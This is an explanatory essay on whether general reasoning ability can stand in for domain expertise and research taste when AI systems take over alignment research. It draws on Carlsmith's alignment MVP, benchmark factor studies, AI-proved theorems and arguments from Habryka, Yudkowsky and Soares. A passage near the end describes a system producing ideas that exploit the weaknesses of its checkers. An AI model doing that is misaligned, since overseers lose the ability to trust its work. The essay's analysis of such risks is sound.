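# Whether general reasoning ability can replace domain expertise in automated alignment research

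## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended and to find out whether they do. The field is young and has few experts, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems plan to hand those systems a growing share of the work. Whether this can succeed depends partly on how far strong general reasoning can replace the knowledge and judgment that specialists build up over years.

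### The plan

Jan Leike, then on the alignment team at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the plan in *Alignment MVP* (2022). He wrote that a shortage of talent was the main thing holding alignment research back, since the field had far more promising projects than people to pursue them. If AI systems took over parts of the work, an organization could make alignment progress by spending money on computing power. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds a worry about speed. He calls human researchers slow and scarce, and imagines a period in which AI labor greatly speeds up the building of more capable AI while safety work still depends on people. In that scenario, the researchers run out of time unless the safety work turns out to be small or developers hold back.

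By late 2026 this was close to the standard view. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls it the AI labs' main alignment strategy. Even critics such as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe it as a leading proposal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and expects that such a system could also work on alignment.

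By mid-August, according to OpenAI's own figures, its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The figures suggest how the work is divided now, but they are weak evidence of what the agents could do if asked, because a plan takes fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

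### Ability, expertise and taste

General ability is the capacity to reason and learn well across many kinds of task. Psychologists study it in people through the g factor, the statistical factor behind the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Hedrih (2026), in *General intelligence and a strong work ethic are the best predictors*, describes it as a broad capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. This section explains the other terms through the example of an invented researcher who spends a week trying to make a small language model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree when a user insists on something false.

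On Monday the researcher finds a statistical method in a paper from another field, understands it by the evening, and sees that it would help with noisy test scores. This is general ability, because nothing in the researcher's training covered the method.

Domain expertise means the knowledge, skills and judgment specific to one field. For example, a researcher with expertise in sycophancy knows which fixes others have tried, and that a model trained against a single test often improves only on that test. So the researcher collects several tests before training anything.

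Some of what experts know is tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but have not written down. On Wednesday the researcher reads twenty of the model's answers and stops the training run because they have become vague. In past projects, this kind of vagueness meant that the model had learned to avoid answering the question. No paper mentions this sign, and the researcher might struggle to describe it to a new colleague. A mechanical engineer who commented on Habryka's *There are only four skills* (2026) made the same point about engineering, saying that practical work is full of traps and that people have documented very few of them. Tacit knowledge can become explicit if someone notices it and writes it down.

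By Friday the researcher has computing time left for one more line of work, and drops the best-scoring fix to investigate the odd finding that the model gives in more readily to users who sound upset. This choice is an example of research taste, which is judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, and what results mean, before the outcome is known. Raemon and colleagues, in *Research Taste*, define it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Experimental taste is the part of research taste that applies once the problem has been chosen, such as deciding whether the next run should vary the training data or the size of the model.

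People disagree about where taste comes from. If it is mostly general reasoning ability applied to hard choices, an AI system that reasons well enough should have it. If it comes from years of failed experiments, the system will need some equivalent of that experience.

### Empirical and conceptual research

These ingredients probably matter in different proportions for different work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, offers a useful division. Empirical alignment research designs and runs experiments towards a goal that somebody has already defined. Conceptual alignment research is theoretical or judgment-driven work on what the goal is, how to reach it and how to measure progress. (Cotton-Barratt also lists direct alignment work, the engineering job of making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data.)

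Designing benchmarks, the standard tests that give a model a score, is hard to classify as either empirical or conceptual work. Experimenters usually build their own, and Cotton-Barratt grants that this is often the hardest part of an empirical project. The article still counts benchmark design as conceptual, because it is easy to imagine AI agents automating the rest of the experimental work while people still supply the tests, and automating the tests would have different consequences.

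Suppose a sycophancy benchmark marks a model down every time it changes its answer after a user objects. A model that never changes its answer, even when the user is right, will get a perfect score. Running more experiments against the benchmark will never expose this fault, because the benchmark scores that behavior as correct. Someone has to start with an idea of what honest disagreement looks like and compare the benchmark with it. Researchers do check benchmarks against each other, but then they need a reason to trust the second one.

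Cotton-Barratt raises the possibility that developers might be better at reasoning about which training methods produce aligned systems than at measuring how aligned a system is. In that case, maximizing the best available score could produce a worse result than following their best guess about which method to use. More skilled automated experimenters would then do more harm if they were working on a poor measure.

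The article also predicts that the two kinds of research will be automated at different times. Automating alignment experiments takes nearly the same capabilities as automating AI development in general, which companies are pursuing anyway, whereas conceptual work lacks a verifiable signal of progress. Carlsmith uses "conceptual" slightly differently, for research that neither experiments nor formal methods can evaluate, but the two usages cover mostly the same work. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) also identifies conceptual work as the main bottleneck, specifically turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter.

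### The alignment MVP

Carlsmith's milestone is the "alignment MVP", meaning AI systems that safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. MVP is short for minimum viable product, the business term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike had used the phrase more loosely, for an AI system aligned well enough to speed up work on aligning more capable ones.

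The argument for aiming at an alignment MVP is that it is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest. But they might be able to build the MVP and still be unable to get any further alone. Carlsmith thinks the MVP is much easier to build, but allows that others may disagree.

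Because the definition includes the word "every", a system that runs excellent experiments on pointless questions does not qualify. The definition covers only the level of the work, not how a system reaches it. A system could match the experts by knowing what they know, or by some route that no human researcher could take.

An alignment MVP also differs from what Carlsmith calls hand-off, the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research sound and safe. Top-level AI researchers might still work under human supervision, with people stepping in only when they spot a problem. The distinction is not firm, and Carlsmith later commented that readers who distrust it can treat the MVP as an AI system that is ready for hand-off without changing much of the analysis.

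Carlsmith lists scarcity of data as one reason the milestone might be missed, because the field has few examples of good work and few experts who could give feedback. An AI system therefore has less to learn from than it would in chemistry, but because the field is young, a newcomer also has less accumulated knowledge to catch up on.

### Four meanings of "replace"

People who argue about whether ability can replace expertise often mean different things. The strongest claim is that the work can be done without the field's knowledge, and a weaker one is that it can be done without an expert's guidance. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) supports only the weaker claim. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and revise alignment experiments with little human direction. Agents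 that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, but every agent had first read a survey of the published methods.

Those agents looked the knowledge up in the survey. This is a much more modest sense of "replace", but it may be the most important one for an AI system that can read a whole literature. Looking things up cannot supply tacit knowledge, which by definition is not in the literature.

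Habryka, who runs a team of generalists, holds that someone who is good at one technical task can reach expert level at any other within six months. On this view researchers still need domain knowledge, but ability lets them learn it in months instead of years. One commenter doubted that even a bright programmer could become a working mathematician in six months.

Finally, a researcher can make up for missing knowledge by trying many ideas. Leike asked what the best of 1,000,000 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and the forum post *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* describes a future in which many thousands of copies of a human-level system work in parallel. If each idea has an independent chance *p* of being good, the chance that *n* ideas include at least one good one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance for 150 ideas is 78%. Chen and colleagues'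 agents tried about that many methods for a single problem.

Someone still has to find the good idea. If reviewers have time to assess only ten of the 150, the chance that a good idea is among them falls to about 10%. If they cannot tell good ideas from bad ones and pick one at random, the chance that it is good falls back to 1%. The formula also assumes that the ideas are independent, but copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Generating many ideas can therefore make up for missing knowledge when the ideas can be checked quickly and reliably, but otherwise it hardly helps.

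### Adding, multiplying, or taking the smaller

Some of the remaining disagreement is about how ability and knowledge combine. In an invented example, researcher A has ability 4 and knowledge 1, and researcher B has ability 2 and knowledge 3. Each researcher's output might be the sum of the two figures, their product, or the smaller of them.

| Output is the... | A (4 and 1) | B (2 and 3) | A with ability doubled (8 and 1) |
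|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| product | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| smaller of the two | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under the sum, a point of ability adds as much as a point of knowledge, so A can make up for its gap in knowledge by getting smarter. Under the product, the gain from added ability is proportional to knowledge. A starts behind B and overtakes B after doubling its ability, but it would have gained just as much by raising its knowledge from 1 to 2, and with no knowledge it would produce nothing. When the smaller figure determines the result, A stays at 1 after doubling its ability and can improve only by gaining knowledge.

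The units are arbitrary and nobody can measure a doubling of ability in this sense, so only the shapes of the three rules apply to real research. The example also assumes that knowledge stays fixed, which Habryka would deny. If A uses the extra ability to learn, and its knowledge rises from 1 to 3, its output becomes 11, 24 or 3, which is higher than B's under every rule.

Which rule fits probably depends on the research. Where a benchmark gives a quick, trustworthy score, agents can try things until something works, and output may behave roughly like a sum. Research that needs several things at once seems closer to the smaller-of-the-two rule. OpenAI makes a similar point about AI research, where one failed step can hold up the entire process. A commenter on Habryka's essay argues that good research is mostly a matter of finding new abstractions for a domain, and is hard because it usually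 demands technical groundwork as well. Nobody has fitted any of the three rules to data on alignment research, and people who disagree about the handover often assume different rules without saying so.

There are three positions on this question. The first, close to Habryka's, is that general ability is enough, because a sufficiently able researcher can quickly learn what a field requires. The second is that researchers must acquire expertise and taste. In support, Hallquist argues in *The Limits of Intelligence and Me* that, for people, more intelligence beyond a certain minimum helps less than expertise does, but leaves open whether this would hold for a superintelligence. The third, which draws on Bowkis and colleagues, is that checking the work limits progress more than ability or expertise does, because human judgment is systematically wrong on many alignment research tasks, and even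 a brilliant or learned researcher is of little use to people who cannot tell whether the work is sound.

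## The case that general ability is enough

### Quick learners

In *There are only four skills*, Habryka draws on his experience running Lightcone, the organization behind the web forum LessWrong. In a given year, its generalist staff may do anything from programming to fixing an overflowing toilet. They are not supposed to delegate tasks they cannot do themselves, so Habryka has watched many of them learn unfamiliar work. He concludes that general intelligence explains most of the differences in how well they perform, that conscientiousness comes second, and that expertise matters less than either. Among equally able and conscientious people in a profession, he sees little difference between those with four years of experience and those with twenty.

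Habryka sorts all work into design, technical, management and physical skills, and his six-month claim covers only moves between skills in the same group. An engineer who has never managed anyone should expect to manage badly for a year or more. He also assumes about 1,800 hours of focused work, after which the learner would match professionals in one narrow specialty but lack their breadth.

Habryka partly conceded to the commenter who had raised research mathematics. He called it one of the hardest fields and agreed that a newcomer would first reach the level of easier jobs within it. But he also pointed to Aubrey de Grey, who is known for work on aging and made a serious contribution to a decades-old problem about graphs. This example shows that an outsider can contribute, but not how often that happens. Another commenter pointed out that almost nobody who learned chess after the age of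 20 has become a grandmaster, even though the game offers perfect feedback and unlimited practice. When a similar point was made about orchestral musicians, Habryka replied that he had not meant fields where competition pushes the standard that high. Excluding those fields is reasonable, but it makes his claim less useful here, because Carlsmith's alignment MVP has to match the top human experts.

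A former founder of a sensor company raised a different problem. Asking one question about market requirements at the start would have saved the founders two years, a few million dollars and the company, but they never asked it. Habryka, replying to someone else, grants that experience is worth a lot but argues that an employer rarely needs everything an expert knows. That does not really answer the founder, who lacked one narrow piece of knowledge and had no way of noticing the gap. A third commenter suspected that Habryka had learned which tasks generalists can pick up and had stopped giving them any others, in which case he would no longer see them fail. Habryka's evidence comes mostly from one organization, and he himself calls the theory "galaxy-brained". The psychometric research he cites supports it better.

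In the exchange that matters most for alignment research, a commenter observed that very technical people can lack research taste, and Habryka replied that research is mostly design, a category in which he includes the search for new abstractions. If he is right, taste carries over from other conceptual work, such as writing or legal argument, and an AI system good at those should bring some of it to a field it has never worked in.

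### Expertise as something learned

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) gives a reason to think an AI system could acquire expertise much faster than a person. Drawing on psychologists such as Anders Ericsson and Gary Klein, Sotala describes expertise as a stock of mental representations, learned structures that a person uses to judge what a situation means, what to expect next and what to do. An experienced firefighter recognizes a typical garage fire and acts at once, while a novice has to reason through the options and often does badly because novices don't know which details matter. Experts use the same representations to mentally simulate what would happen in an unfamiliar situation. For example, a firefighter can picture attaching a rescue harness in several places and see that one would put dangerous force on the victim.

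On this account, expertise is necessary, but acquiring it doesn't require a human career. People build their representations by trying things and getting feedback, and neural networks also learn from data which features to attend to. A person can study only one game of chess at a time, while an AI system can study many in parallel. Sotala estimates that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained for maybe a year in total, while Lee had been playing professionally since 1995.

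Feedback can also come from existing records. Chess students learn a lot by predicting a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up. Sotala suggested that an AI system could test its predictions about people against forums, videos and scientific papers in the same way. Developers now train language models similarly, by having them predict the next piece of existing text.

Sotala's example of general reasoning beating specialists is a forecasting tournament. Its best forecasters were more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified data, although they had no special knowledge of most of the questions. One question was whether scientists would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. A forecaster named Bill Flack began by looking up the domain knowledge he needed, reading about polonium testing until he was satisfied that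 it could work on someone who had been dead for years. However, the analysts may have been easy to beat, since Sotala also cites research in which experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts.

Some professions provide too little feedback for people to develop expertise. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau that puts weather forecasters and chess masters among the good performers, and clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts among the bad ones. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never find out. Alignment experiments with a trustworthy score are more like weather forecasting. Conceptual alignment research is more like intelligence analysis, and learning quickly doesn't help much there if feedback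 never comes.

### General models against specialized ones

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares strategies that engineers designed with strategies that a model learned for itself. Programming contests set algorithmic problems and score the answers automatically with hidden tests. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to work through a problem at length before answering. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), OpenAI created o1-ioi by training o1 further on programming problems and adding a hand-built contest strategy.

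The system split each problem into its scored parts and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part. The model also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them. It then ranked the groups, using weights the engineers had tuned on earlier Olympiads, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest part. This strategy scored 213 points, whereas choosing the 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average.

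OpenAI's next model, o3, had no contest strategy of this kind. It generated about 1,000 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation.

| System | Rating on the contest site CodeForces | IOI 2024 score, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | not reported |
| o1-ioi with the full hand-built strategy | 2214 | 213 |
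| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points. During its training, o3 had developed a checking method that nobody had built in. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs. This does part of the job of the engineers' test-and-group procedure.

The comparison is uneven because o3 had much more reinforcement learning, and the version that took the Olympiad problems had also been trained on newer data. o3 was "general" in the sense that it worked without human-designed contest tactics, but it had still had plenty of practice. So OpenAI showed that a model can learn some of the expertise that engineers would otherwise supply, in a domain where a computer can mark every attempt.

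Specialization still helps, though. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained models on worked solutions to past contest problems. Their system for the 2026 Olympiad scored 535.4 out of 600 in an unofficial run under contest conditions, while the best human contestant scored 498.27.

Their other experiments show how much the starting model matters. A large model trained for one pass on about 478,000 worked solutions beat a much smaller one trained for three passes on 1.2 million and then with reinforcement learning. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, the special training raised the small model's score from 21.7% to 48.5%, and the large one's only from 45.5% to 50.7%. GLM 5.2, which had none of this training, scored 66.0%. The large model gained less than the small one, probably because it already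 had much of the knowledge in the solutions, and also because it trained on fewer of them. It should have gained more if ability and knowledge multiplied. In this domain, general ability seems to make up for a good deal of special training.

### One factor or many

If a single ability lies behind performance on all these tasks, a model that gets better at programming should also get better at alignment research. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), from the research organization Epoch AI, looks for such an ability using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave a positive weight to each of the main benchmarks. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of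 benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories.

The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognized this as the profile of Anthropic's Claude models.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

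Newer studies also find a large first factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, and the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance shared by the benchmarks. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the studies use different models and count variance differently. Zhu also predicted each model's results on benchmarks of professional work from its average on the other tests. The average alone explained 77% of the variance, and a version with three factors explained 81%.

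But release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor. Newer models have better data and training methods, so they would improve on every test at once even if the underlying abilities were unrelated. Removing the time trend lowered the factor's share of the variance to 59.6%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no drop. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that on four benchmarks the first factor's share fell from 92% to 64% once reasoning models arrived, but the second figure comes from only four models.

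This evidence does not settle which of Epoch AI's two worlds is the real one. In the contingent world, alignment research would need its own training data and investment, and would not necessarily improve along with programming. The benchmarks in these studies mostly cover tasks such as science questions, programming and office work, so it is a guess whether performance on conceptual alignment research would follow the same factor.

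### Results from autumn 2026

In 2016 Sotala observed that theorem-proving programs could identify valid steps but not which ones were worth taking, and suggested that adding learned intuition might eventually give them superhuman mathematical ability. The results of late 2026 look a lot like that. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The system had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

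The conjecture is about polynomials whose many variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always stays between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when that variable flips. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if the value varies appreciably, some variable must have an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of the polynomial's degree *d*, however many variables there are. The new proof gives a bound of roughly 1/*d*⁶.

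Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains how the conjecture limits quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm reads its input *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can imitate the algorithm by reading influential variables one at a time until none is left. The polynomial is then nearly constant, so the computer knows roughly what the quantum algorithm would answer. A quantum computer therefore cannot save exponentially many reads on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

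The system started from much human expertise. Researchers had already turned a loose question about the power of quantum computers into an exact statement about polynomials, the kind of work Cotton-Barratt calls conceptual. David Turturean and Jim Halverson, who led the project at Physical Superintelligence, had an agreed problem and a proof checker to verify a solution. Their company also supplied the research system around the model, and Aaronson does not know how much that system contributed. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

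Experience can also mislead a field. The work of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to the power ω, which is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that ω is 2. In November 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Here too the field had supplied a precise question, dating from the late 1960s, but many of its experts had been sure of the wrong answer. Aaronson had doubted that ω was 2, but he never expected that proving any lower bound above 2 would be much easier than resolving P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

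The person directing the model supplied much less when it decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Carter Church, an engineer at the security firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra one blurry scan of the letter. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model transcribed the marks and broke the code, two skills that normally belong to different specialists. DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026) adds that it wrote programs and compared its results with historical material. Church may have known more about codes than most people, but he did not have to do the specialists' work.

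Experts still helped before and after the letter was deciphered. The researcher Satoshi Tomokiyo maintains a list of unsolved ciphers that included the letter, and by Church's account Tomokiyo checked the solution and corrected the listed date from 1807 to 1809. Church published the key and a program that reproduces the decoding. Checking was much easier than solving, since a wrong key would be unlikely to produce a coherent military briefing. Other outsiders are also doing this kind of work, and The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes AI as helping non-specialists read historical sources more generally.

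### What the models had already read

A skeptic can accept all of these results and still deny that general ability replaced expertise in any of them. Language models have read much of the published literature in almost every field, so a model that proves a theorem may know more of the relevant mathematics than any one specialist. For example, Physical Superintelligence acknowledges that the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others.

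The general factor is open to the same objection. Krakauer reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found such a factor across 591 language models but concluded that the scores reflect achievement rather than intelligence. They compared this achievement to crystallized intelligence, the psychological term for accumulated knowledge, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence, which people use to solve new problems.

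One experiment by Ficek and colleagues comes fairly close to separating the effect of knowledge from that of practice. Without studying any worked solutions, their small model practiced on contest problems for 30 steps of reinforcement learning, and its score on the 2025 Olympiad rose from 21.7% to 24.9%. A copy that first went through the worked solutions three times reached 48.7% after the same amount of practice. More practice might have narrowed the gap, but with this much, the model learned far more from other systems' solutions than from its own attempts.

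Still, knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Four Stanford researchers knew the literature on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture well enough to prove a special case in August 2026, but they did not find the full proof. Neither did earlier AI models, which had read most of the same papers. Better reasoning probably made the difference, though the model's knowledge of several fields may also have helped. The Stanford researchers wrote to Physical Superintelligence that the proof combines several lines of work "in a rather magical way". It is hard to say how much of that came from reasoning and how much from wide reading. A clean test would need a model that reasons equally well but has never seen the field's papers, and none of these results comes from such a model.

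There is therefore no support here for "replace" in its strongest sense, doing the work without the field's knowledge. There is some support for trying many ideas in place of knowledge. When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit 10,000 programs per problem instead of 50, its score rose from 213 to 362 without any selection strategy, because the contest's own tests showed which programs worked.

The case is strong for the other two meanings, looking the knowledge up and learning it quickly, which are hard to tell apart in a language model. General ability can replace a specialist's years in the field, and often a specialist's guidance too, if the knowledge is written down or the system can practice against a trustworthy score until it learns what it needs. The researcher in the earlier example, who stopped a training run because the model's answers had become vague, relied on knowledge that may meet neither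 condition.

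## The case that expertise and taste must be acquired

### Brilliance against practice

In *The Limits of Intelligence and Me*, Chris Hallquist argues that expertise usually wins when "untrained brilliance goes up against domain expertise". Hallquist grew up assuming that sheer intelligence would be enough to win at anything mental, but the strategy game StarCraft began to undermine that belief. Hallquist had always beaten friends at chess but lost almost every StarCraft match against strangers online, mostly because they had played far more. Hallquist had also guessed at the designer's philosophy and drawn false conclusions from it, which a few tests or an online guide would probably have corrected.

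One game is weak evidence, and an hour with the guide might have narrowed the gap. A commenter also pointed to Jeremy Howard, who had won several of Kaggle's data prediction contests and told specialists that generic methods did better than their decades of knowledge. Both cases have fast, clear feedback. On Kaggle, a generalist can see from the score which method works, but in StarCraft the opponents have been learning from the feedback for much longer, so a newcomer starts behind.

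Hallquist makes an exception for a superintelligence, because the gap between it and Einstein would be far bigger than any gap between people. But that may not help much with the handover. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. According to the forum post *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* (2025), they hold that an AI system able to do all the alignment work would have to be superhuman, and would already be too dangerous to trust. If they are right, people would already need to have aligned any system capable enough to do without expertise. Someone who thinks they are wrong can hope for a safe system somewhat above the best human researchers, but nobody knows whether Hallquist's rule would still hold at that level.

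Hallquist also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who trained as a physicist, on why able people underrate other fields. The physicists Hanson learned from believed they could enter any other field and make faster progress than the people already in it, if progress was possible at all. Hanson suspects they had tried the other field's problems for perhaps an hour, got nowhere with the methods they knew, and decided the problems were impossible because they didn't know other methods existed. Hanson, who has also worked in philosophy and AI, says people in most academic fields know a lot.

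Language models have read so widely that, unlike these physicists, they are unlikely to give up on a problem because they have never heard of the right technique. But they could still fail to see that the technique applies, and if alignment needs methods that nobody has invented, they can't learn those methods by reading.

### Why alignment might be an extreme case

Yudkowsky had worked on alignment for about two decades when he wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that nobody can pay geniuses from other fields $5 million apiece and expect great alignment work. In his view, people can recognize these geniuses because their fields give quick feedback on results, and they may do worse where feedback is slow. They also chose fields in which their talent would be easy to see. Yudkowsky thinks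 they probably do not know where the real difficulties lie and "cannot tell the difference between good and bad work", and that the people funding them can't either.

Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people have better odds than someone picked at random, especially if they are in their twenties, truly interested and well read, but he expects little from almost anyone. He would have somewhat more hope if funders separated promising large payments afterwards to anyone who produces good work from paying people in advance because they might produce it. Paying afterwards removes the need to predict who will succeed, but someone still has to recognize good work, and he says the field cannot do that.

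Yudkowsky also describes how experts normally develop. A bright young scientist ignores the warnings of cynical veterans, tries something that turns out to be very hard, fails repeatedly and becomes a cynical veteran. In alignment, he argues, the first major failure could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. He therefore tells newcomers to adopt the veterans' pessimism before they have failed themselves.

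Yudkowsky's argument applies to only part of the field. Alignment experiments on today's models routinely fail without killing anyone, and researchers learn from the failures. The argument also needs the premise that the decisive difficulties appear only in systems too powerful to fail safely. If that is true, years of experiments on weaker models will give people and AI systems much less of the expertise they need.

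His account is also awkward support for the view that expertise must be acquired. He says the ability to notice deadly problems unprompted is opaque even to him, and that he doesn't know how to train others to do it. So he denies that general ability is enough, but what he thinks is missing could be a rare talent rather than something people learn.

### Producing ideas and judging them

The forum post *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* starts from Yudkowsky's passage and asks whether training could supply the missing ability. Tao, a famous mathematician, stands in for any extremely talented young person. The question is whether a motivated 20-year-old Tao, with Yudkowsky among his mentors, would make much more progress on alignment than anyone has so far.

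The post divides intelligence into two clusters. One is roughly what IQ tests measure, such as working memory, speed and pattern recognition. The other, "consistency of world model", means building deep models of a subject over long periods and noticing even small contradictions in them. The post says that, very roughly, the first lets a person suggest ideas and the second lets them judge ideas, and that this judgment is a large part of research taste. It counts Tao and John von Neumann as extreme in the first and Einstein in the second. It also attributes to Yudkowsky the remark that "the problem is that the verifier is broken", meaning that the trouble lies in judgment.

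Suppose 1% of a researcher's ideas are good, and the researcher accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 ideas, they accept 90 good ones and 990 bad ones, so only about 8% of the accepted ideas are good.

| Change | Share of accepted ideas that are good |
|---|---|
| none | 8% |
| twice as many ideas | 8% |
| 2% of ideas are good instead of 1% | 16% |
| researcher accepts 1% of bad ideas instead of 10% | 48% |

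More ideas do not improve the share, and better ideas improve it less than better judgment does. Judgment has such a large advantage because good ideas are rare in the example. If half the ideas were good, the researcher's mistakes would matter much less.

The post's author suspects that thinking techniques could greatly improve judgment, especially in people with very high IQ. One learnable habit is to look for a counterexample whenever one forms a hypothesis. The author guesses that a person's effective judgment is roughly the larger of their natural judgment and the judgment they get from technique. If so, von Neumann would overtake Einstein with good enough training. This brings the argument close to Habryka's position, because people would have to acquire judgment, but the smartest would acquire the most. The author is unsure how much of the skill people can learn, and asked experienced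 researchers which abilities they rely on.

A reply to the post objects that good judgment also affects which ideas a person produces. A clever person without it will find ideas that exploit the weaknesses of whoever is checking them, while a wiser person will avoid such ideas from the start. For an AI system, the 10% error rate in the example would therefore not stay fixed. If the system got better at producing persuasive ideas but not at judging them, it would get more of its bad ideas accepted.

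### Research that takes years in sequence

Soares gives a different reason why adding talent might not help. He claims that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in about a quarter of the time. He says that whenever someone with real vision enters the field, they go off in a new direction. He sees no synergy between the research programs of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, and thinks that adding John Wentworth speeds up neither of them. Assistants and collaborators might make a researcher with vision twice as fast. Soares has tried several ways to get researchers to stack, and none worked, though he allows that others might succeed.

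In his simplest model, every direction eventually works but takes 30 years, so recruiting more leaders saves no time. He adds that real directions differ in length, so recruiting more would help a little. Suppose each direction takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. A single leader needs 30 years on average. If four start together, the first to finish takes 24 years, and with nine it takes 22. The gain is small because no direction in this example takes less than 20 years. If a few directions were very short, trying many would save much more time.

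In his other model, Soares supposes that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broadly human-level abilities or better, takes 1,000 person-years of research, 900 of which come in five-year pieces that people can do in parallel. In principle, 180 people could finish those pieces in five years, though he thinks it more realistic to expect 1,800 people to take ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four pieces, each needing 25 consecutive years of work, so the whole project takes at least 25 years even with unlimited staff. If AGI is 26 years away, research that completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too few for the other four pieces.

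The figures are made up, and Soares says his real picture is more complex. The argument depends on whether long sequential pieces exist. He points to Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed someone to withdraw for years and rework the basic concepts. He also thinks fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation learns the technical tools and is young enough to see the problem differently. By contrast, many people can observe the behavior of current AI models at the same time. His division between sequential and parallel work largely matches the one between conceptual and empirical research.

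Fast AI systems could escape part of this limit. The 25 years are years of human thought, which a system that thinks 50 times as fast could do in six months. But some of that time may be spent waiting for experiments. If 20 of the 25 years are thinking and five are waiting, a fiftyfold speedup in thinking reduces the total to 5.4 years. Soares expects a handful of years at most between the first rudimentary AGI and the end of the time available, so waiting could be a bigger constraint than thinking. The recent proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows that AI can finish in days what people had not managed in almost two decades, although people had already decided what to prove.

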